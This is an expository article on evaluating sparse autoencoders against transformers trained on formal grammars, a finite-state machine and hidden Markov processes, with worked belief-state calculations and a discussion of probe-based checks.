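# Testing sparse dictionaries on transformers trained on formal languages and hidden Markov processes

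## What a sparse dictionary is and why it is tested on data with a known source

A sparse dictionary is a tool for interpreting the internal activity of a neural network. It takes that activity at a given moment, which is a long list of numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The hope is that each direction stands for one thing the network tracks. The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Much of the work with SAEs studies models of ordinary text. Nobody has a list of what such a model tracks, so the dictionary can't be checked against one. A smaller line of research trains transformers on artificial strings whose source is fully known, such as matched brackets, and checks the dictionary against that source.

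### The network and its activations

A transformer language model takes a string as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or here mostly single symbols) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The loss has no term for grammar, nesting or state, so the model learns these only to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

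Each token enters as a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the string, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Both parts take the vector at a position as input and add their output to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the stream's final value.

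When a model tracks a quantity such as the number of open brackets, usually no single neuron activation or residual stream coordinate goes up and down with it. Many neurons in the MLP respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything, because the whole space could be rotated, and the rotation undone in the weights that read from it, without changing the model's behavior.

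A second reason is superposition, which means that a network can store more quantities than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five quantities of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. When the quantities were usually nonzero, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each quantity was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

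Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so if the directions have length 1 and one quantity has the value 1, reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, when the right answer is 0. This is tolerable when few quantities are on at once, because a ReLU with a small negative offset can cut off the faint false readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two sparse quantities are stored in a single number, every linear readout leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained, while with a ReLU readout the unexplained share vanishes as the quantities become rarer.

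### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, whose experiments on grammars come up repeatedly below, write it as

SAE(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Here x is an activation vector with d entries (128 in their transformers). The encoder matrix W_enc and the bias b_enc turn x into h numbers, and σ, usually a ReLU, sets the negative ones to zero to give z. The decoder multiplies each entry of z by the matching column of W_dec, adds up the products, and adds the bias b_dec. Each of the h units is a latent, with an activation (its entry in z) that changes from token to token and a fixed direction (its column of W_dec). The directions together form the dictionary. Usually h is larger than d, because the aim is to separate more quantities than x has dimensions. Menon and colleagues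 used one to eight times d, and Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

The reconstruction loss is the squared error ‖x − SAE(x)‖², averaged over many tokens. On its own it is nearly useless for finding meaningful directions, because an SAE with enough latents can rebuild its input perfectly from almost any set of directions that spans the space. Sparsity is therefore needed to choose among these sets. This assumes that a single token involves only a few of the things a model might track, so the right directions should allow a description with few active latents.

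There are two usual ways to enforce this. One adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute latent activations times a constant:

L = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A larger λ pushes more latents to zero, but it also distorts the values of those that stay active. If a vector of length a lies exactly along one latent's direction of length 1, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so z is always less than a. The other method, top-k, has no penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, list the absence of this shrinkage among top-k's advantages, along with the convenience of setting the number of active latents directly.

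Neither method is guaranteed to find the right directions. Suppose a model stores two variables along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both variables equal 1 on many of the same tokens. On such a token, a dictionary with one latent for each variable has an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the L1 penalty favours the dictionary that merges the variables.

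### Why good scores do not settle the matter

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known directions from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, matching numbers that would be unknown for a real model. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71. (Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance, so 1 is perfect.) Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent ones, while the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%.

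A reconstruction score of 0.71 is not great, and a dictionary with a better score might have had better directions. But even a nearly perfect score can mislead. In some language models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary for such a model can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. When they trained SAEs twice on such models, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in the other.

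The other common evidence is that the latents make sense to a reader. Usually a language model describes a latent from the tokens on which it fires, and a test measures how well that description predicts where the latent fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings the scores were close to those of trained models, probably because text already contains many sparse, nameable patterns and a random network preserves them. The latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, but the scores did not capture this difference. The gap between random and trained was wider in the smallest models, so readable latents may be somewhat stronger evidence, though still not proof, in the tiny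 transformers that researchers train on formal languages.

Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in a trained language model. SAEs whose directions or firing patterns stayed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the near-random SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones scored 0.72.

With ordinary text, we cannot directly measure what these scores stand in for. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a single metric to judge whether their autoencoder was working, but did not find a satisfactory one. They relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, reconstruction loss, how often latents fired, and toy models where they knew the right answer.

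Vision researchers had met the same difficulty with autoencoders meant to separate the factors behind an image, such as shape and position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that independent factors can be scrambled together in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of images, so a method given only the images cannot distinguish the true factors from a scrambled set. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The theorem doesn't rule out SAEs, because they add an assumption of sparsity, but that assumption has to be right for the data.

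### Strings with a known source

The remedy is to choose data for which the right answer is known. The quantities of interest, called generating variables, are known from the process that produced the data, and a good predictor needs them. Three kinds of process supply these variables.

A grammar is a set of rewriting rules, and a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) gives each rule a probability. Generation starts from one symbol and applies rules until only tokens remain, which produces nested strings such as `( [ ] )`. To predict the next token, a model has to track which brackets are still open. After `( [`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`.

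A finite-state machine is in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them along permitted transitions. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) uses a machine with 100 numbered states and writes each state as two digits, so a walk through states 18, 00 and 39 becomes the string 1 8 0 0 3 9. The transformer receives the digits without their grouping into pairs and must infer which state the machine is in.

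A hidden Markov model (HMM) also moves between states, but the tokens it emits may not reveal which state it is in. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that cycles through a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit, and can produce 0 1 1 0 1 0. Someone who starts reading partway through and sees a 1 cannot tell whether it is the fixed one or the random one. They can at best assign a probability to each state. This distribution is called a belief state, and it is itself a generating variable.

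In all three cases the experimenter can compute the correct value at every token and compare it with the latents. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested SAEs on made-up activations. They planted the directions themselves, so every quantity lay along a direction by construction, and they scored the SAE by measuring the angle between each planted vector and the nearest latent. Such a test shows how an SAE behaves when its assumptions hold. Shi and colleagues note that applying the conclusion to a trained network requires checking that the network really stores things in that form.

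When a transformer is trained on brackets, the experimenter knows the variables but not the vectors that encode them, because training determines the encoding. The transformer might represent nesting depth along one direction, on a curve, or as a set of yes-or-no signals for different depths. It might not represent depth at all if a simpler rule predicts the next token almost as well. So there is usually no true direction to compare with the dictionary's directions, and the researcher has to compare latent activations with the values of the variable over many tokens. This makes the test more realistic, but it also makes failures harder to interpret.

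### Three separate questions

If nothing in a dictionary matches nesting depth, the transformer may never have represented depth, or the SAE may have failed to recover it. If a latent does match depth, the transformer may or may not use it. Any test of this kind therefore has to check whether the model represents the variable, whether the dictionary isolates it in one latent or a small, specified group of latents, and whether the model uses what the dictionary isolated.

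To check whether a model carries a variable, researchers usually train a probe, a simple predictor (often linear) that learns from the correct answers to read the variable from the activations. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess moves, where the known variable is the board position. On a score of how well single latents matched properties of the board, the best dictionaries reached 0.48 and linear probes 0.98. The activations therefore contained the board position, but the dictionaries captured only part of it. However, the probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts. A poor match on these concepts is weaker evidence against the dictionary, since the model may not have represented them well.

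Testing whether the model uses a latent requires a different sort of evidence, because an SAE is trained only to reconstruct the model's activations, not on what the model does with them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their latents could therefore, in principle, reflect patterns in the training data that have no bearing on the network's function. To check, researchers change a latent while the model is running, often by clamping it at a fixed value, and see whether the output changes as expected from the latent's supposed meaning. With brackets or a state machine, the expected change can be quite exact, since the rules of the source determine which tokens may come next.

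## Choosing a process and listing the variables a predictor needs

To check a dictionary against a known source, researchers need a list of the variables it should find. They draw up the list by asking what someone would have to remember about the string so far to predict the rest. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a general condition under which a summary of the past tokens is enough. Any function of the future tokens must have the same expected value given the summary as given the whole past. The whole past meets this condition trivially, so the useful summaries are the small ones. The condition covers all future tokens, not just the next one, and most of the variables listed for the grammars below are needed only to predict the later tokens.

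### Three small grammars

Dyck-2 is the language of correctly matched strings of two kinds of brackets. Menon and colleagues generate it with the following rules, in which S is the start symbol and | separates alternatives:

S → S S | B₁ | B₂
B₁ → ( S ) |
B₂ → [ S ] | [ ]

Replacing S with B₁, B₁ with ( S ), the new S with B₂, and B₂ with [ ] gives `( [ ] )`. To check a string, a parser keeps a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. The parser adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the last entry, and the string is invalid if the two brackets are of different kinds. The depth is the number of entries on the stack, which is the number of brackets still open. In `( [ ] [ ( ) ] )`, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

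Menon and colleagues expected to find a depth variable in a Dyck-2 model, but depth isn't enough for prediction because it leaves out which kinds of bracket are open. At depth 8, for example, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible stacks. The last entry on the stack determines which bracket can close, and depth directly affects the next token only at 0, where nothing can close and the string may end. A predictor still has to track depth throughout the string to detect when it has returned to 0.

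To get the probabilities exactly right, a predictor must also count the completed groups at every level that is still open. Suppose that S splits into S S with probability 1/4. After one complete group inside a bracket, the bracket closes next with probability 3/4, the probability that S did not split. After two complete groups, S must have split, and the bracket closes next only if neither half split again, which has probability 9/16. Menon and colleagues do not list the count of completed groups, and a model could write valid brackets without it.

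Expr, their second language, consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. Its operands are the digits 0 to 9, and it has three operators that take one argument, three that take two and three that take three:

S → O | D
O → U S | B S S | T S S S

Here D stands for any digit, and U, B and T stand for the operators with one, two and three arguments. The operator comes first, so brackets are unnecessary. A single counter is enough to track the number of expressions still needed. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the whole expression is complete. Each symbol begins one needed expression and adds n more, where n is its number of arguments, so it changes the counter by n − 1. A digit lowers the counter by 1, a one-argument operator leaves it unchanged, and two- and three-argument operators raise it by 1 and 2.

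| Token | (start) | bin | un | 4 | tern | 7 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter afterwards | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In ordinary notation this string is bin(un(4), tern(7, 0, 3)). The counter reaches 0 at the 3, where the string ends. As with depth, most values of the counter make no difference to the next token. Whenever it is above 0, the grammar expands another S, with the same probabilities whether one expression is due or six. Tracking the counter lowers the training loss only by helping the model predict the end of the string, but a model that lost count in the middle would mispredict where the string ends.

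The third grammar is a fragment of English:

S → NP VP
NP → Pro | N | NP Conj NP | Adj N
VP → V | V NP | VP Conj VP | VP Adv

NP and VP are noun and verb phrases. The six word classes (nouns, pronouns, adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions) have ten tokens each, and the grammar has no agreement or relative clauses. Menon and colleagues expected one variable for each word class. Word class is enough to predict what follows an adjective, since only a noun can, but it is not enough for a noun. Before the verb, a noun belongs to the subject, and a verb or a conjunction has to come next. After the verb, it belongs to an object, and the sentence continues with a conjunction or an adverb, or stops. The predictor therefore also needs a variable for whether a verb has already appeared.

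Sometimes even this doesn't determine the grammar's next step. In a sentence that begins "she sees dogs and", the conjunction may join another noun phrase to "dogs" or another verb phrase to "sees dogs". Both are consistent with the string so far, so the best a predictor can do is assign each a probability. The grammar has a hidden state until the next word, which usually resolves the ambiguity.

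### A machine with a hundred states

TokFSM, the finite-state machine of Tamkin and colleagues, has no nesting. Each of its 100 states has 10 randomly chosen successors, each reached with probability 0.1. A walk through 64 states becomes a string of 128 digits, two per state. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to reproduce a difficulty of real text, where the tokens a model reads are not the units that matter.

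The variables a predictor needs depend on whether the latest digit is the first or second of a state's two digits. After a second digit, the last two digits identify the current state, and the predictor needs nothing else. After a first digit, it needs both that digit and the previous state. Suppose state 18 can lead to 00, 04 and eight states that don't begin with 0. After 1 8 0, the next digit is 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the 0 follows some other state, the possible next digits may be different.

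The machine that Tamkin and colleagues built has 100 states with ten successors each, and 686 combinations of a state and the first digit of the next state can occur. Each of their MLP layers has only 128 neurons, far too few to give every state and combination its own neuron, so TokFSM tests whether a method copes with superposition.

### Mess3 and the belief update

Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state favours a different token and can be named after it. In the version that Shai and colleagues (2024) used, the process stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x = 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability x = 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's favoured token with probability α = 0.85 and each other token with probability (1 − α)/2 = 0.075.

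A matrix for each token combines the two steps. The one for A, which I will write T⁽ᴬ⁾, has these entries:

| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| B | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| C | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The entry from B to A, for example, is the probability of moving to A times the probability of emitting token A there, 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. The entry from A to B is 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375. The entries differ because the token depends on the state the process enters, not the one it leaves.

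Later descriptions of this process differ, so it is worth checking the matrices themselves. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) gives the same values of α and x. But *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes 0.85 as the probability of staying in a state, and *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure*, an explainer by John and David, gives 90%, 5% and 5% as the probabilities of the three tokens. In the matrices, 90%, 5% and 5% are the transition probabilities between states. Swapping the token and transition probabilities produces a different process, in which the observer is 90% sure of the state after one token instead of 85%.

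Now take an observer who knows the matrices and sees only the tokens. The observer's belief is a row vector η of three probabilities. When a token t arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ᵗ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᵗ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is just the sum of the entries above it. That sum is also the probability that the observer had given to t.

Before the first token, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Moving between states leaves it unchanged because the moves are symmetric. If the first token is A, multiplying each entry by that state's probability of emitting A and rescaling gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

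For the second token, the observer first allows for a move. The probability of state A becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and B and C get 0.11375 each. What happens next depends on the token:

- A second A multiplies these by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, giving 0.6566, 0.0085 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum, 0.6737, gives about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013).
- A B multiplies them by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, giving 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by 0.1632 gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

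The string BA would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the order of the tokens matters as well as how many of each there are. The observer never becomes certain of the state, even after a long run of A's. The probability of state A levels off at about 0.989, because the process might have just moved to another state and emitted a disfavoured token.

These numbers also show why we should look for the belief rather than the true hidden state. Of all the runs of Mess3 that begin with AB, 59% are in state B at that point, 36% in A and 5% in C. A transformer that receives AB computes the same activations in all of these runs, so no latent can fire exactly when the process is in state B, and a dictionary that lacks one has not failed. The next token is B with probability 0.77 if the true state is B, and 0.11 otherwise. An observer who sees only the tokens, or even the best possible model, can do no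 better than predict B with the weighted average of these probabilities, 0.50.

Plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, the beliefs after all possible strings form a fractal. John and David explain this by comparison with a way of drawing the Sierpinski triangle, in which one starts from any point and repeatedly applies one of three maps, chosen at random, each of which shrinks the triangle into a different part of itself. In Mess3 the tokens do the choosing. After an A, for instance, the belief must lie in a smaller triangle whose corners are (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593), wherever it was before. Each further token maps the whole pattern into a part of itself again. (The maps distort as well as shrink, so the copies are not exact.)

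### The Bloch Walk and the product process

A belief over n states has n − 1 free dimensions, but a process whose beliefs vary in two dimensions need not have three hidden states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) introduced a counterexample called the Bloch Walk, which emits the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two numbers are enough to predict it, but no HMM with finitely many states can generate it.

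The name comes from quantum physics. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate the process, and the two numbers are coordinates of the qubit's state in a slice through the Bloch ball. The data are still ordinary random digits, and one can treat the process as a generalised HMM, which uses the update formula above but doesn't require the vector to be a list of probabilities. Here the vector is (1, u, v), where the point (u, v) lies in a disc and u and v can be negative, and the column **1** becomes (1, 0, 0).

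Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give the matrices. With the parameter values they mostly used (1 and 3, for two parameters that are also called α and β but have nothing to do with Mess3), the probabilities of the four tokens come out as

0.25 + 0.15v, 0.25 − 0.15v, 0.25 + 0.15u, 0.25 − 0.15u.

At the start u = v = 0, and all tokens are equally likely. A 0 moves the point (u, v) to (0, 0.6), which raises the probability of another 0 to 0.34. If the next token is a 2 instead, the point moves to (0.6, −0.48). Another 2 then becomes more likely, and 1 is now more likely than 0, with probabilities of 0.32 and 0.18. The variable to recover is the point's position in the disc. Unlike the triangle of Mess3, the disc has no corners, and there is no set of definite hidden states for latents to represent.

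The product process has several such hidden variables at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues ran three copies of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks side by side and merged their five outputs into a single token. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations has its own number. In the numbering they describe, the outputs 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1 become token 200, and the outputs 0, 1, 1, 3 and 1 become token 201. The transformer gets only the token's identity, so it isn't told that tokens have parts or that 200 and 201 share three of them.

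If the five processes are independent, the ideal observer can keep five separate two-dimensional beliefs, for a total of 10 dimensions. An observer who treated them as a single process would need a joint belief with 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Both give the same predictions, and the next section covers which one transformers use.

Shai and colleagues (2026) also built two variants. In one, each process's output sets the parameters of the next, but five separate beliefs still suffice, because the observer can read those outputs off the token. In the other, noise swaps each token for a random different one with probability ε. Five separate beliefs are then no longer enough, because the noise makes them depend on one another. When one part of a token looks very surprising, the whole token was probably noise, so the observer should trust the other four parts less too.

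### What speaks for each choice

Sparse dictionaries suit discrete variables much better than belief states. In TokFSM, the machine is in one of 100 states at a time, so a dictionary with one latent per state would be both sparse and correct, and each latent is easy to score by how often it fires on the right state. Both dimensions of a Mess3 belief vary on almost every token and have no natural "off" value. Shai and colleagues (2026) point out that this conflicts with the sparsity assumption behind SAEs. Testing only discrete variables therefore favors the method, while testing only beliefs may evaluate it on something it wasn't designed to do. Depth and the Expr counter fall in between, since a dictionary could reasonably use one latent that grows with the count or a separate latent for each value.

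Training on a discrete process does not guarantee discrete activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) cites work on recurrent networks that reproduced the jumps of an HMM through continuous internal dynamics.

Results are easier to interpret when the process has only one factor. If a dictionary does badly on a single Mess3, the cause cannot be confusion with another variable. But with only one factor, the experiment can't test whether the dictionary separates variables, which is what people want it to do in a language model. The product process tests this directly, but it is harder to predict. Levinson used the same combination of five processes with different parameters and deliberately made it hard to predict. Random guessing is right 0.2% of the time, and his trained transformer was right 7.1% of the time. When a dictionary only partly recovers a variable from such a process, some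 of the error may come from the transformer.

The remaining choice is how clearly the tokens reveal the state. In Mess3, as Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, α controls how strongly each state prefers its own token and x how readily the state changes. The extremes are uninteresting for opposite reasons:

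- At α = 1, each token names the state, and the belief always sits in a corner. There is nothing left to infer.
- At α = 1/3, every state emits all tokens equally often, and the belief never leaves the centre.
- At x = 1/3, the next state is equally likely to be any of the three. The belief then depends only on the latest token and tells the observer nothing about the next one.

Beliefs are less certain in the Mess3 factors of the main product process, which have α = 0.6 and x = 0.15. After AA, the belief in state A is 0.735, compared with 0.975 in the single Mess3 above, and no run of A's can raise it above 0.818. Most of these beliefs are away from the corners, so a dictionary that marked only the near-certain cases would miss more of them. It therefore helps to vary the parameters, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does with Mess3 and other families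 of HMMs.

All these processes are very different from ordinary text, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tries to narrow the gap. Its hidden variable moves among eight states, each of which steers a language model's writing along the direction of a different SAE latent. These latents are chosen to be hard to spot by eye, but an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the model's output probabilities in each state can compute the exact belief, which has seven dimensions. The text also has countless properties that nobody has listed, so a latent in the dictionary being tested that matches none of the eight states could be meaningless or could track one of those properties. With Dyck-2 or Mess3, one can at least hope that the list of variables is complete.

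### One language, several lists

The main problem with this hope, and with the whole approach, is that a process fixes the probabilities of its strings but not how to describe them, and different descriptions have different variables. Menon and colleagues regard their variables as necessary and sufficient for generating the data, but they acknowledge that each language may have several equivalent reformulations. They chose the ones they found most intuitive for a model that writes from left to right.

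They work out one alternative for Expr, an algorithm that uses no counter. It marks the tokens after which exactly one more expression is due. At a one-argument operator, it marks the operator and moves on. At a two-argument operator, it jumps to the last token of the first argument and marks that. At a three-argument operator, it does the same with the second argument. At a digit, it moves on.

In the table's string, bin un 4 tern 7 0 3, the algorithm starts at bin. The first argument of bin is un 4, so the algorithm jumps to the 4 and marks it. The next token is tern, whose second argument is 0, so the algorithm jumps to the 0 and marks it. Only a digit remains after that. The counter is 1 at the two marked tokens and nowhere else.

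Menon and colleagues call this procedure much more convoluted than counting, and they take a latent that fires at these positions as good evidence that the model counts. The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives. The algorithm has to find the end of an argument it has not read yet, which a left-to-right model can't do, and finding the end takes a counter or a stack of its own. But there are simpler rivals. The counter always equals

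1 − (digits so far) + (two-argument operators) + 2 × (three-argument operators).

A transformer could keep these three tallies along separate directions and combine them only when the result is used. A faithful dictionary would then contain three latents, none matching the counter, so it would fail when scored against the experimenter's list.

The same thing happens with the other grammars. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and a model that kept the whole stack would not need to store depth separately. In the English fragment, nine states are enough to decide which word class may come next, even though it looks like a language of nested phrases. The states record the class of the last word, whether a verb has come yet and, after a conjunction, what stood before it (nouns and pronouns can share a state). A model therefore doesn't need to represent noun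 phrases or verb phrases, and someone looking for latents for "inside a noun phrase" might find none even if the model had learned the grammar perfectly.

Shai and colleagues (2024) note that infinitely many HMMs generate the same process, and that an HMM can even generate matched brackets if it is allowed an infinite chain of states. For example, splitting state A of Mess3 into two states that behave identically doesn't change the probabilities of the strings, but there are now four hidden states and the belief lies in a tetrahedron.

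Shai and colleagues argue that every process has one canonical geometry, given by the probabilities it assigns to all possible futures, and that this corresponds to a minimal set of states. Merging the two copies of A restores the triangle. However, the geometry does not determine a canonical set of axes. The choice of axes doesn't matter for a linear probe, which can convert one set of coordinates into another, but it does matter for a score that matches single latents to single variables.

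The same variable can also be named in more than one way. In the Mess3 process worked through above, if the observer's belief in state A is p, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659p. Because this probability is a linear function of p, a latent that tracks one also tracks the other, and no amount of Mess3 data can show whether it represents a belief about a hidden state or a forecast of the next token. Separating the two requires a process in which different beliefs lead to the same forecast. Shai and colleagues used one that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who does not know where the cycle started can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

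## Checking that the transformer carries the variables

When a dictionary has no latent for a variable, the transformer may not carry that variable, or may not carry it at the chosen layer or training checkpoint. Researchers can check this before they train any dictionary. They compare the transformer's loss with the best possible loss, fit a linear probe for the variable, test the probe on held-out strings, and repeat the fit under conditions where it should fail.

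### The loss and the probe

When the source is known, the lowest possible loss can be computed. For a hidden Markov model, one runs the belief update along many strings and averages −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the token that came next. This average is above zero because the tokens are partly random. For the third token of a string from the single Mess3 process of the last section, a model that gives all three possible tokens equal probability has a loss of log 3, or 1.099 with natural logarithms. The lowest possible loss is 0.858 for a model that uses only the previous token and 0.813 for one that uses both earlier tokens.

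The difference of 0.045 is easy to overlook on a plot that starts at 1.099. But a model whose loss stays at 0.858 makes the same prediction after AA as after BA, although the correct belief in state A is 0.975 after AA and 0.593 after BA. A small excess loss can therefore hide a large gap in what the model represents, especially for variables that rarely matter, such as the Expr counter.

The loss also doesn't show which variable is missing, or where in the network the others are. That takes a probe. For belief states, Shai and colleagues (2024) used ordinary linear regression. If aᵢ is the activation vector for input i and bᵢ is the correct belief, they chose the matrix W and the vector c that minimise

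Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − (Waᵢ + c)‖².

This check allows only linear maps because activations usually carry traces of the tokens themselves, and a flexible enough predictor could compute the belief from those traces even if the transformer had not. Linearity is also a fair standard for a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder computes linear functions of the activations and then sets most of the results to zero.

### Mess3, and beliefs spread over several layers

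Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3. It had four layers with one attention head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of 10 tokens. They ran all possible inputs through it and recorded the residual stream after the last layer. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the activations closely reproduced the fractal inside the triangle. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.02 in the belief.

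A regression with 64 inputs is flexible enough to fit a pattern by chance, so the controls matter. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error stayed about the same. When they shuffled which string each point of the fractal belonged to, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. Across several training checkpoints, the fractal emerged gradually and the regression error fell along with the loss. The shuffling control does not test how well the regression would do on an untrained network or a plain record of the latest tokens, so those need separate controls.

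On Mess3, the triangle could still be a by-product of the next-token forecast. The Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process emits two random bits, then their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). It can separate beliefs from forecasts because different beliefs can give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of different beliefs. These matched the distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). So the transformer had kept distinctions between beliefs that don't affect the next-token forecast.

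However, the transformer had not kept all the variables in a single layer. The regression worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the streams of all layers into one long vector. This gives the regression several times as many coordinates to fit, while RRXOR has at most 1,024 strings of ten bits, and they describe held-out and shuffling tests only for Mess3. Chance alone probably couldn't produce an R² of 0.95, but a held-out test on RRXOR would be reassuring.

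The poor fit in the last layer likely has an architectural cause. Information moves between positions only through attention, so after the last attention step, a position's residual stream affects only the prediction of the next token. The model can then drop any information that doesn't help with that prediction.

This matters for the grammars too, because nesting depth and the Expr counter also don't affect most next tokens. A dictionary trained on the final layer might lack a depth latent only because the model has discarded depth by then.

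A linear probe can fail even when the transformer carries the variable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer for RRXOR whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts perfectly, but the belief states are not linear in its activations. They therefore regard the linear encoding in trained transformers as an empirical finding, not something that good prediction requires.

### Why the middle of the network holds a different pattern

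The exact belief update is a chain, in which the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, and its attention can only add up contributions from them. In the first layer, a contribution can reflect only the token at that position and the position itself. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out a version of the update that fits this restriction and called it constrained belief updating:

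r = π + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − π].

Here π is the belief before any token, and P(S | zₛ) is the belief about the current state given only the token at position s. Each token adds a correction that does not depend on the other tokens.

In Mess3, each transition multiplies any deviation from the uniform belief by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. A token n steps back therefore adds the same correction as the latest token would, multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in one-layer transformers, where the attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and shrank with distance at about this rate. The vectors that attention added up pointed towards the corners of a triangle, with one corner for each token.

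One of their transformers had data with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, so each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. For runs of A's, the formula and the exact update give these beliefs in state A:

| | A | AA | AAA | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained sum | 0.600 | 0.747 | 0.827 | 0.926 |
| Exact belief | 0.600 | 0.735 | 0.788 | 0.818 |

The sum overshoots because it doesn't account for the earlier A's having already made another A likely. With more informative tokens, it can exceed 1 and so no longer be a probability. For the Mess3 process with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, it reaches 1.29 after AA. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after attention matched the formula closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and deviated from it outside that range.

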